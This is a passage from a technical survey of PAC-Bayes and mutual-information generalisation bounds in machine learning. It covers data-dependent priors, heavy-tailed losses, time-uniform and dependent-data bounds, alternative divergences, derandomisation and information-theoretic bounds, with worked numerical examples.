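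However, the size of the full model can still affect the bound through C. In the matrix example, Wang and Yang bound C by a quantity of order 110,000 times a logarithm, so unless the hidden constant is tiny, C exceeds 1,490 ln n at any realistic sample size. The leading factor is also large. For predictions between −1 and 1 and noise with variance 1, their formula gives L = 36, and the best ω makes the factor 144/n. With an RLCT of 10 and 10,000 examples, the first term alone is 1.3, while the excess squared error cannot exceed 4. The bound also keeps the ln n that localisation removes. It helps to explain why extra parameters need not hurt, but it can't be used to certify a particular network, because the RLCT depends on the unknown true function.

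### Does a trained prior hide the learning?

One objection to sample splitting is that most of the learning happens while training the prior, and the KL term doesn't measure it. In the worked example, if the posterior were the prior learned from the first 5,000 examples, the KL would be zero. The bound would then amount to a test on the other 5,000 examples, and a 2% error on them would give a guarantee of 2.9%. A small KL shows that further training changed the predictor very little, but it doesn't explain why the first 5,000 examples produced a good predictor.

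Dziugaite and colleagues accept part of this. They write that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should use most of any extra data for training and keep a small part for an ordinary test. But they consider such a test useless for understanding generalisation, since it "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes".

"On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds" shows that a prior trained on data sometimes gives a tighter bound than any prior chosen without data. Among priors chosen without data, the posterior averaged over all possible samples has the smallest expected KL. The prior can instead depend on a random part of the sample, which is then excluded from the error estimate. For the linear bound, this helps on average exactly when it lowers the ratio of the expected KL plus ln(1/δ) to the number of examples left for the estimate.

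Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples, where most of the input dimensions are noise. The step size at example t is 1/t, so the first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the variance that the data add to the weights. The expected bound is above 1 with the best fixed prior, but about 0.15 with the best prior that depends on those 24 examples. The classifier generalises well, so the first bound is vacuous because its prior cannot depend on the data. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the example depends crucially on the shrinking step size.

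They then tested neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, centring the prior on weights learned from the first part of the training data. In all three cases, the best bound used some data for the prior. On MNIST, it was 11%, compared with a previous best of 46%. Training to a lower error made the bound looser, apparently because the extra training moved the weights in ways the prior couldn't predict.

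In a further experiment, they trained networks by minimising the bound directly. As they used more of the data to learn the prior, the error and the bound both fell, until that share reached about 90%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, the network's error was about 20% and the bound about 23%. With a 90% split, such a bound is computed from only 5,000 photographs, and its KL term measures only how far the network moved from the prior learned on the other 45,000.

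## What happens when the standard assumptions change?

The theorems so far assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the sample size is fixed in advance, and that the examples are independent. They also need a finite KL divergence, and they bound only the average risk of a randomised predictor. Each assumption enters the proof at one step, so we can change that step and keep the rest of the argument.

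### Unbounded losses

Squared error has no upper limit, and neither does cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The proof needs a limit only for Hoeffding's inequality, which controls the average of exp(λ(R(w) − R̂(w))) over samples. A weaker condition is enough. The loss ℓ(w) on a fresh example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every real s,

E[ exp( s(ℓ(w) − R(w)) ) ] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2).

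If the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the proof uses λ²σ²/(2n) in place of λ²/(8n). At the best λ, the margin is √(2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n). Losses between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, which gives the familiar margin. For other losses, the user has to assume a value for σ, because no finite sample can rule out rare, very large losses.

The best λ still depends on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues group the possible outcomes by the size of the KL and fix the best λ for each group beforehand, which avoids a grid of λ values. In one version, this replaces KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) with 1.1 KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + 5.6. The method also covers losses with somewhat heavier tails, for which the exponential average is finite only when λ is small.

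For some losses the average of exp(sℓ) is infinite for every positive s, even though all their ordinary moments are finite. The lognormal distribution is an example. Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, therefore work with moments instead of exponentials. Fix p > 1, let q = p/(p−1), and let M_q = E_P E_S[ |R(w) − R̂(w)|^q ]. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

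|R(Q) − R̂(Q)| ≤ (M_q/δ)^(1/q) · ( E_P[ (Q(w)/P(w))^p ] )^(1/p).

The proof has two steps. Hölder's inequality takes the place of the Donsker-Varadhan formula and splits the average gap under Q into two factors, one for the gap and one for the ratio Q/P. Markov's inequality then bounds the average of |R(w) − R̂(w)|^q under P by M_q/δ. With p = q = 2 and i.i.d. data, the margin becomes

√( v(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) / (nδ) ),

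where v is the variance of the loss, averaged under the prior, and χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(Q/P)²] − 1.

This bound depends on δ much more strongly than the earlier ones. The standard proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, and taking the logarithm turns 1/δ into ln(1/δ). This proof applies it to a q-th power, and taking the q-th root leaves (1/δ)^(1/q). With q = 2, reducing δ a hundredfold makes the margin ten times larger. For 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a Q that picks one classifier, the margin is 0.71, compared with 0.062 from the union bound.

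A larger q weakens the dependence on δ if the q-th moment is finite. Sub-Gaussian losses have finite moments of every order, so Alquier and Guedj can choose q = 2 ln(2M/δ) for a class of M predictors. This restores the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ and reduces the margin in the example to 0.106.

Heavy tails do less harm if the loss is non-negative and the user only wants an upper bound on the risk. Such a bound fails when the empirical risk is far too low, and a few huge losses can only push the empirical risk up. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, a finite second moment is enough to control the exponential average. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove a bound of this kind. For i.i.d. data and a fixed sample size it reads

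R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λm(Q)/(2n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ,

where m(Q) is the expected squared loss on a fresh example, averaged under Q. If every predictor's expected squared loss is at most 1, the margin for the 100 predictors is 0.12 at the best λ, while the χ² bound gives 1.4 under the same assumption. The polynomial dependence on δ is therefore avoidable here, although the user still has to assume a limit on m(Q).

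### Sample sizes not fixed in advance

Someone might recompute a bound after every new batch of data and stop collecting once the bound falls below 10%. The standard theorem allows a failure probability of δ at each sample size separately, so the chance that the bound fails at some point can be much larger than δ.

A union bound over sample sizes makes any PAC-Bayes bound hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues allow a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at sample size n, so the probabilities sum to δ. This adds 2 ln(πn/√6) to the bound's numerator, or 14.3 nats at 1,000 examples.

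Chugg and colleagues use a supermartingale instead. This is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. A gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. Here the process is, for each predictor w,

N_t(w) = exp( λ Σ_{i≤t} (R(w) − ℓ_i(w)) − tλ²/8 ),

where ℓ_i(w) is the loss on example i. Each new example multiplies N_t(w) by a factor whose mean is at most 1, by Hoeffding's inequality. The average of N_t(w) under the prior is again a supermartingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale with initial mean at most 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game thus has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars.

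Replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's in the standard proof gives a bound for every sample size. For λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all t ≥ 1 at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂_t(Q) + λ/8 + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/(λt),

where R̂_t is the average loss on the first t examples. If λ is the old λ divided by n, this is exactly the linear bound at t = n, so validity at all other sample sizes costs nothing there. But the term λ/8 never shrinks.

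To fix this, Chugg and colleagues average the supermartingale over λ with Gaussian weights. For losses between 0 and 1 and any m > 0 fixed in advance, the calculation gives a margin of

√( (t+m)/(2t²) · ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ½ ln(1 + t/m) ) ).

The derivation requires a factor of 2 on KL(Q‖P) and ln(1/δ), which is missing from the result printed in the paper. The table compares the margins for 100 classifiers, with δ = 0.05 and a Q that puts all its probability on one of them.

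| Examples seen | Sample size fixed in advance | Union bound over sample sizes | Constant λ = 0.247 | Gaussian average, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.123 | 0.196 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| 4,000 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.007 |

The kl bound is harder to extend, because kl(R̂‖R) is not a sum over examples. Chugg and colleagues treat it as a process running backwards in time, which adds roughly 2 ln ln(2t) + 1.3 nats and loosens the bound somewhat further between powers of two. The coin-betting method from the section on tightness does better, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that it makes Maurer's bound valid at every sample size with √(π(n+1)) in place of 2√n. At 10,000 examples that is 177 instead of 200, so the stronger guarantee is also slightly tighter than Maurer's original.

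### Dependent data

Ville's inequality saves only a logarithmic term compared with the union bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues see its main advantage in online learning, where later examples depend on earlier ones. Each factor of the supermartingale needs a mean of at most 1 given the past, which doesn't require independence. Let μ_i(w) be the expected loss of w on example i, given all the earlier examples. Chugg and colleagues show that, for losses between 0 and 1 and data from any source, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and t at once,

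(1/t) Σ_{i≤t} E_Q[μ_i(w)] ≤ R̂_t(Q) + λ/8 + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/(λt).

The left side is an average of conditional risks, which can differ greatly from the risk on a fresh example. Suppose again that the sample is one coin flip written down n times. After the first entry, the past determines each later one, so its conditional mean is the recorded value. The theorem still holds but gives no information about the coin's true mean of one half. Chugg and colleagues warn that there is "no free lunch" in dropping the assumption. Conditional risk is the right quantity for predicting the next item in a sequence, such as the next token in a text.

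A bound on the long-run risk requires the dependence between examples to fade with time. Alquier and Guedj measure this dependence with mixing coefficients α_j, which range from 0 for independence to 1/4 for complete dependence between examples j steps apart. For a stationary sequence with losses between 0 and 1, M_2 is at most the sum of α_j over all integers j, divided by n. The sum is at most 1/4 for independent data. If α_j is 0.9^|j|/4, the sum is 4.75, so the bound needs 19 times as many examples to reach the same margin. Alquier and Guedj also extend the argument to autoregression with heavy-tailed data, giving what they believe is the first PAC bound for time series without a bounded loss or exponential moments. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) derives PAC-Bayes classification bounds for processes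 that start afresh at random times.

### Other divergences

The bound from Hölder's inequality doesn't contain a KL term, and many other divergences can take its place. An f-divergence is D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(Q/P)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The choice f(x) = x ln x gives the KL divergence, and f(x) = x² − 1 gives χ². *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) states the general change of measure, which implies that for any function g of the predictor,

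E_Q[g] ≤ D_f(Q‖P) + E_P[f*(g)], where f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0.

For the KL divergence, f*(y) is e^(y−1), so the proof has to control an exponential of the gap. For χ², f*(y) is 1 + y²/4 when y ≥ 0, so a second moment is enough. χ² therefore suits heavy-tailed losses, but it is much larger than the KL. For two Gaussians with equal variance and means three standard deviations apart, the KL is 4.5 nats and χ² is about 8,100. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) gives χ² bounds for bounded, sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential losses.

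The Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(Q‖P) = ln( E_P[(Q/P)^α] ) / (α − 1),

puts the same kind of moment on a logarithmic scale and approaches the KL as α approaches 1. For Gaussians of equal width it is exactly α times the KL. Its main use here is for single predictors drawn from Q.

In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive such inequalities from the fact that discarding information cannot increase an f-divergence. Let E be any set of predictors, such as those with a large gap. If we record only whether a predictor belongs to E, the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities Q(E) and P(E) is at most D_f(Q‖P). For the KL, this means kl(Q(E)‖P(E)) ≤ KL(Q‖P). If misleading predictors make up a millionth of the prior and the KL is 1 nat, Q can give them at most 9.5% of its weight. The calculation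 in the section on modern proofs gave 12% because it used a convenient function h rather than the best one.

Liu and colleagues find no improvement on the best earlier inequality for the KL or χ². They do improve those for several other divergences, including the squared Hellinger distance, and add a new one. For any γ ≥ 1,

Q(E) ≤ γP(E) + E_P[ max(Q/P − γ, 0) ].

The last term of an older inequality is the total weight Q puts on the region where Q/P exceeds γ. In the new inequality, the last term is only the amount by which Q's weight on that region exceeds γ times P's. If P is uniform over 100 classifiers and Q is uniform over ten of them, Q/P is 10 on those ten. With γ = 5, the last term is 1 in the older inequality, which makes that inequality vacuous, and 0.5 in the new one.

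### When posterior and prior do not overlap

All these divergences use the ratio Q/P, so they can't give a useful bound if Q puts all its weight where P has none, as with a deterministic network and a continuous prior. Changing the prior may not help. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives an example in which the KL is infinite with probability one for every prior, because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many points and the learned point is almost never one of them.

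Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the KL with the cost of moving probability from Q to P. Let c(w,w′) be the cost of moving a unit of probability between two predictors, and let OT_c(Q,P) be the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other. Write Δ(w) for R(w) − R̂(w), and suppose that on almost every sample

Δ(w)² − Δ(w′)² ≤ C_n c(w,w′) for all w and w′.

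Then, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q with finite average cost at once,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( C_n OT_c(Q,P) + ln(n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ).

The proof uses the standard argument to bound the average of Δ² under the prior P, then adds the most this average can change when the posterior Q replaces P. It never uses the ratio Q/P, so both distributions can be point masses.

The difficulty is finding a small C_n. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then C_n = 4L always works, but this value doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Beck and colleagues get smaller values from classical learning theory, which uses up part of the failure probability δ. For linear regression with bounded inputs, labels and weights, C_n shrinks like 1/n. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, inputs have length at most 1, and labels and weight vectors have size at most 0.7.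 If the prior and posterior are single points a distance of 1 apart, their formula gives a margin of 0.19 at 1,000 examples and 0.02 at 100,000.

In the version for total variation distance and binary classification, C_n is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/n, where d is the VC dimension. Since total variation is at most 1, this bound is never much worse than a VC bound, but for large networks it is also too loose to be useful unless Q is very close to P.

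Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind covered only the Wasserstein-1 distance, where the cost is the distance itself. Beck and colleagues state a bound for costs equal to the distance to the power p, for any p ≥ 1. It requires the loss to differ between any two predictors by at most a constant times the cost between them. When p > 1 and straight lines connect the predictors, only a constant loss satisfies this, because splitting a line into k equal steps reduces the total permitted change by a factor of k^(p−1). The bound for p > 1 is therefore informative only when there are gaps between predictors, as in the finite grid in their first experiment.

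In their second experiment, they classified handwritten 3s and 5s. They gradually moved a Gaussian posterior from the prior's centre towards separately trained weights. The KL bound was tighter for the first 80% of the way. After that, the transport bounds were tighter, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

### From a distribution to one predictor

A weighted majority vote is deterministic, and its error rate is at most 2R(Q), as noted in the section on McAllester's theorems. This follows from Markov's inequality. Let e be the share of Q's weight on predictors that are wrong on a fresh example. Its mean is R(Q), and it is at least 1/2 whenever the vote is wrong. The factor of two can't be improved using R(Q) alone, because the vote's error rate equals 2R(Q) when exactly half the weight is wrong on some examples, none is wrong on the others, and ties count as errors.

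Voting helps when predictors make different mistakes. R(Q) doesn't measure this, but the average of e² does, because it is the probability that two independent draws from Q are both wrong. Suppose R(Q) is 0.30 and two draws are both wrong on 10% of examples. The factor-two bound on the vote's error is 0.60. Applying Markov's inequality to e² gives 4 × 0.10 = 0.40, a second-order bound of the type Masegosa and co-authors developed in 2020. The C-bound, which Lacasse and co-authors introduced in 2007, uses the variance of e, here 0.10 − 0.30² = 0.01. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality then gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20²) = 0.20. A PAC-Bayes bound for pairs of predictors can estimate the average of e² from data, with 2KL(Q‖P) in place of KL(Q‖P).

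Another option is to predict with the mean w̄ of the posterior. If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality gives R(w̄) ≤ R(Q), so every upper bound on R(Q) also holds for R(w̄). This covers linear models with squared error, but not neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error is, the same argument applies to a predictor that averages the networks' outputs over Q.

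One can also draw a single network from Q and keep it. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) proves single-draw bounds with Hölder's inequality. With a Rényi divergence of order 2 and the kl function, the argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) ≤ ( D_2(Q‖P) + ln(2√n) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / n.

With 10,000 examples, a KL of 500 nats, equal-width Gaussians and a drawn network with 2% training error, the D_2 bound on that network's risk is 15.2%, compared with 9.95% for the average over Q. The single-draw bound that uses the log-ratio ln(Q(w)/P(w)) is usually tighter here, because that ratio is typically within about 32 nats of 500, while D_2 is 1,000. But D_2 doesn't depend on which network is drawn, so the user can compute it before the draw.

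The older approach to bounding the error of w̄, the network at the centre of Q, uses margins. The margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes a 2018 version by Neyshabur and co-authors. It restricts Q to networks whose scores stay within γ/4 of those of w̄ on every input, so their margins differ from those of w̄ by at most γ/2. If w̄ is wrong on an example, every network in the restricted Q has a margin below γ/2 on that example. If one of these networks has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, w̄ has a margin below γ. A PAC-Bayes bound for the restricted Q therefore limits the error rate of w̄ to the fraction of training examples on which w̄ has a margin below γ, plus the usual complexity term. The noise must be small enough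 to keep the scores within γ/4 of those of w̄, and less noise means a larger KL.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead calculate exactly what it costs to replace Q with its mean. For losses between 0 and 1, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(w̄) ≤ R̂(w̄) + Ω(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ,

where Ω(Q) = ( R̂(Q) − R̂(w̄) ) − ( R(Q) − R(w̄) ).

The first bracket is the increase in training loss when noise is added to w̄, and the second is the same increase on new data. For a linear predictor with squared error, Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in each weight raises the expected loss on an input x by s²‖x‖². With s = 0.1 and 100 independent standard normal features, the increase is about 1, and the bound from the simple convexity argument includes all of it. With 1,000 training examples, Ω is typically only about 0.005, because the increases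 on training and new data nearly cancel.

Nobody can compute Ω for a network, since it contains the true risk. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it for all Gaussian posteriors of a fixed width whose centres lie in a given ball. The bound shrinks like 1/√n and grows with the first and second derivatives of the network's scores with respect to its weights, so it is smaller in flat regions. An earlier margin method by Banerjee and co-authors leaves an error term that doesn't vanish as the sample grows. However, the new method needs a smooth loss, which excludes the 0-1 loss, and its general bound can't provide a numerical certificate because it contains an unspecified absolute constant.

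## How do mutual information bounds relate to PAC-Bayes bounds?

Mutual information bounds use the same change of measure as PAC-Bayes bounds but with a different reference distribution. They grew out of the statistical problem of estimating how far off a reported result will be, on average, when researchers choose which result to report after looking at the data.

### Bias from choosing what to report

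Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give the example of Alice, who has data on 1,000 people and measures how strongly the activity of each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change. She reports the gene with the highest correlation. That gene probably ranks first partly by chance, so its correlation will tend to be lower in a new study. Standard corrections can account for this because Alice fixed the procedure in advance. Bob has the same data but plots it first, then changes the time period and drops half the genes because of what the plots show, which makes it much harder to say how many comparisons he has made.

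To cover both cases, let φ₁, …, φ_m be all the results a researcher might report, with true means μ₁, …, μ_m, and let T be the number of the one the researcher picks. If every φ_i − μ_i is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2 I(T;φ)),

where φ is the whole list of results. The mutual information I(T;φ) measures how much the choice depends on the values in the list. It doesn't matter how the researcher arrived at the choice.

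Suppose the list contains 1,000 independent Gaussian results that are pure noise, and the researcher reports the largest. Then I(T;φ) is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the bound is 3.72σ. The true average of the largest result is about 3.24σ, and the ratio of the bound to this average approaches 1 as the list grows. Reporting one of the top ten at random instead lowers the information to ln 100. This matches the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound, which is ln(M/k) when Q is spread evenly over k of M predictors.

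The bias also depends on the data. If one result is strong enough to come first in 99% of samples, and the other 999 share the remaining 1% equally, the information is only 0.125 nats and the bound falls to 0.50σ. If a researcher instead picks the measurement with the largest sample variance and reports its mean, there is no bias when the data are Gaussian. Sample means and variances are then independent, so I(T;φ) is zero even though the choice depends heavily on the data.

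### From reported results to learned predictors

A learning algorithm is in the same position as Alice. The possible results are the empirical risks of all the predictors, and the algorithm tends to pick a low one. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the argument to infinite classes and replaced the list of empirical risks with the sample itself. For losses between 0 and 1, their theorem states that

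|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ √( I(W;S)/(2n) ).

The sample determines the empirical risks, so I(W;S) is at least as large as the information in Russo and Zou's version, but it is usually easier to calculate or bound. With 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, I(W;S) is at most ln 100, so the average gap is at most 0.048. The union bound gives a larger value, 0.062, because it bounds the gap with 95% confidence rather than on average.

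Positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. Xu and Raginsky therefore also bound the average size of the gap, |R(W) − R̂(W)|, by √((I(W;S) + ln 2)/(2n)), which is 0.051 here. They prove a high-probability version too. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the algorithm's randomness, the size of the gap is at most

√( (2/n)( I(W;S)/δ + ln(2/δ) ) ).

At δ = 0.05 this is 0.44, about seven times the union bound. The term I(W;S)/δ appears because mutual information is an average over samples. An average of 4.6 nats could come from 92 nats on 5% of samples and zero on the rest.

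### One proof with two reference distributions

Let Q be the posterior that the algorithm produces from the sample S, and let P* be the average of Q over all possible samples, which is the marginal distribution of the learned predictor W.

The PAC-Bayes proof holds the sample fixed and applies the Donsker-Varadhan formula to Q, with the prior P as the reference distribution:

λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ exp(λ(R(w) − R̂(w))) ].

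The mutual information proof applies the same formula to the pair (W, S). Its reference is a pair in which the predictor comes from P* and is independent of the sample:

λE[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ I(W;S) + ln E_S E_{P*}[ exp(λ(R(w) − R̂(w))) ].

In both proofs the reference predictor ignores the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it and bounds the average of the exponential over samples by exp(λ²/(8n)). The PAC-Bayes proof then needs Markov's inequality to get from that average to the sample in hand, which adds ln(1/δ). The mutual information proof has already averaged over samples, so it is finished:

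E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ λ/(8n) + I(W;S)/λ.

Because this bound holds in expectation, λ can take its best value, √(8n I(W;S)), without a grid of candidate values. This gives Xu and Raginsky's bound, and repeating the argument with a negative λ extends it to the absolute value of the expected generalisation gap.

Other PAC-Bayes bounds can be converted to mutual information bounds in the same way. Maurer's bound becomes kl(E[R̂(W)]‖E[R(W)]) ≤ I(W;S)/n, without the ln(2√n) term. Hellström and colleagues find this result implicit in McAllester's work from 2013, although nobody stated it in this form until 2022. If the 100 classifiers include one that always fits the sample perfectly, this bound limits the average risk to 0.0046, while the square-root version limits it to 0.048.

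### The best prior

The two complexity terms differ by an amount that we can calculate exactly. For any prior P, split the log-ratio in the KL divergence into two parts:

ln(Q(w)/P(w)) = ln(Q(w)/P*(w)) + ln(P*(w)/P(w)).

Now average over w drawn from Q and over all samples. The first part becomes I(W;S), by the definition of mutual information. The second part depends only on w, whose overall distribution is P*, so its average is KL(P*‖P). Therefore

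E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = I(W;S) + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is never negative and is zero when P = P*, so the average posterior P* is the prior with the smallest expected KL. This minimum is the mutual information. A mutual information bound is therefore a PAC-Bayes bound in expectation with the best possible prior.

For example, suppose an algorithm chooses among 100 classifiers, but for this data distribution it only ever chooses four of them, each equally often. With a uniform prior, the KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The mutual information is ln 4, or 1.4 nats. The difference of 3.2 nats comes from not knowing beforehand which four classifiers the algorithm would choose. With 1,000 examples, knowing this would lower the bound on the average gap from 0.048 to 0.026.

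### A result found more than once

Zhang's 2006 inequality already leads to average bounds that contain the expected KL. Catoni's 2007 monograph contains the decomposition above and identifies the smallest expected KL as the mutual information between the sample and the learned parameter. Catoni's localisation technique also uses a prior that depends on the unknown data distribution. Alquier writes that it "was missed by the community, and later rediscovered as 'mutual information bounds'".

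The papers from 2015 to 2017 show little contact between the two fields. Russo and Zou mention PAC-Bayes only briefly, as related to work on algorithmic stability. Xu and Raginsky cite neither McAllester nor Catoni. They cite a 2006 paper by Zhang that contains the inequality mentioned above, but as a source for the Gibbs algorithm. In 2021, Banerjee and Montúfar, and separately Grünwald and co-authors, explored the connection.

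Hellström and colleagues suggest that results kept being rediscovered because the subject fits equally well into statistics, computer science, electrical engineering and physics. Rediscovery also happens within PAC-Bayes. Alquier recalls often having to reject conference submissions that re-proved known results or proposed weaker bounds than existing ones, and admits he may have made the same mistake.

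### What each kind of bound is good for

Someone with one dataset can calculate a PAC-Bayes bound, and the bound holds for every posterior at once. Calculating a mutual information bound is harder because I(W;S) depends on P*, which in turn depends on what the algorithm would have done with datasets the user didn't draw. The bound also holds only for the algorithm whose mutual information it contains.

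Its strength is in analysing an algorithm on paper, because mutual information obeys convenient rules. Processing the output cannot increase it, so rounding the weights or adding noise to them after training can only lower the bound. It also adds up over successive steps. If one step produces W₁ from the sample and the next produces W₂ from the sample and W₁, then

I(W₂;S) ≤ I(W₁;S) + I(W₂;S|W₁),

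where the last term is the further information that W₂ carries about the sample once W₁ is known. Suppose someone uses the same 10,000 examples to choose one of 100 sets of input features and then one of 1,000 classifiers that use those features. The two steps reveal at most 4.6 and 6.9 nats, so the average gap is at most 0.024. This holds however the second choice depends on the first, which is the kind of problem that Bob's analysis posed.

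Xu and Raginsky also tried to design an algorithm from their bound, by minimising E[R̂(W)] + I(W;S)/λ. This requires knowing the data distribution, so they replaced I(W;S) with the upper bound E_S[KL(Q‖P)], where P is fixed. The Gibbs posterior minimises both this new objective and the linear PAC-Bayes bound.

### Bounds from single examples

Mutual information can be infinite even for a simple algorithm. Suppose the examples Z₁, …, Z_n are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The algorithm outputs their average W as its estimate of μ, and its loss on an example z is (W − z)². The expected loss on new data is σ² + σ²/n, because W has variance σ²/n. On the training examples it is σ² − σ²/n, because W is the number that fits them best. The average gap is therefore 2σ²/n.

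But the sample determines W exactly, and W varies continuously, so I(W;S) is infinite. A PAC-Bayes bound with any fixed prior has the same problem. A single example, on the other hand, says little about W. The squared correlation between W and Z_i is 1/n, and for two Gaussian variables with squared correlation r the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r). So

I(W;Z_i) = ½ ln( n/(n−1) ),

which is about 0.005 nats for 100 examples.

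Bu and co-authors showed in 2020 how to use this. The average gap is the mean, over i, of E[R(W) − ℓ(W,Z_i)], where ℓ(w,z) is the loss of w on z. Each of these terms is the average gap for a sample of size one, so the mutual information bound applies to it separately. For losses between 0 and 1 this gives

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( I(W;Z_i)/2 ).

The individual-sample bound is never worse than the original one, because the terms I(W;Z_i) sum to at most I(W;S) when the examples are independent, and the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average.

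Squared error has no upper limit, so the Gaussian example needs a separate calculation. It gives a bound of σ²(1 + 1/n)√(2 ln(n/(n−1))), or roughly σ²√(2/n). (Hellström and colleagues treat the squared error as sub-Gaussian with parameter σ and get a slightly different formula with the same rate.) The bound is finite but shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the true gap, which shrinks like 1/n.

Much of the difference comes from noise unrelated to learning, because even the loss of μ, the best possible estimate, varies a lot from one example to the next. In a 2022 paper, Wu and co-authors therefore subtracted the loss of μ from the loss of W on each example. This leaves the average gap unchanged, because μ doesn't depend on the sample. But W is typically within about σ/√n of μ, so the remaining difference in loss varies by only about 2σ²/√n. For large n, using this as the sub-Gaussian parameter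 gives √(2 · (4σ⁴/n) · 1/(2n)) = 2σ²/n, which is the true gap. Another method, stochastic chaining, uses increasingly fine approximations to W and gives 13σ²/n.

| Average gap for the Gaussian mean, σ = 1 | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Bound from I(W;S) | infinite | infinite |
| Individual-sample bound | 0.143 | 0.0141 |
| Stochastic chaining | 0.130 | 0.0013 |
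| Individual-sample bound after subtracting the loss of μ (large-n approximation) | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

Conditional mutual information, the subject of the next section, offers another way to avoid infinite values.

### Why single examples cannot give a PAC-Bayes bound

Harutyunyan et al. (2022) showed that the individual-sample bound has no high-probability version in general, because the generalisation gap can be large even when W is independent of each individual example.

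In one such construction, each example consists of an item from a very large collection and a fair coin flip. A predictor is a set containing half of the items, and its loss is 1 on items in the set and 0 on the others, so every predictor has a risk of 1/2. If the sample has an even number of heads, the algorithm outputs a random half of the collection that contains none of the training items, so the empirical risk is 0. If the number is odd, it outputs a random half that contains all of them, so the empirical risk is 1.

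With two or more examples, a single example carries no information about whether the number of heads is even. An item is therefore as likely to be inside the learned set as outside it, and I(W;Z_i) is exactly zero. The individual-sample bound correctly gives an average gap of zero. But the gap is +1/2 on half of all samples and −1/2 on the other half. A PAC-Bayes bound built from single examples would have to guarantee almost no gap with 95% confidence, and it would be wrong half the time.

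Pairs of examples do reveal the problem. Two training examples are always both inside or both outside the learned set, while this is true of two fresh examples only about half the time. If the sample has three or more examples, each pair therefore carries about ln 2 nats of information about W. Hellström and colleagues note that bounds in probability are possible with subsets of two or more examples.

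### Blocks of examples

*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) covers the cases between a single example and the whole sample. Divide the sample into J blocks S₁, …, S_J of m examples each. Let Q_j be the posterior averaged over all the examples outside block j, so that it depends only on S_j. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed prior P,

E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √( (1/(2n)) Σ E[KL(Q_j‖P)] ),

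where the sum runs over the J blocks. (The paper prints 4n in place of 2n, because it misstates Pinsker's inequality.) With a single block, this is the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound in expectation.

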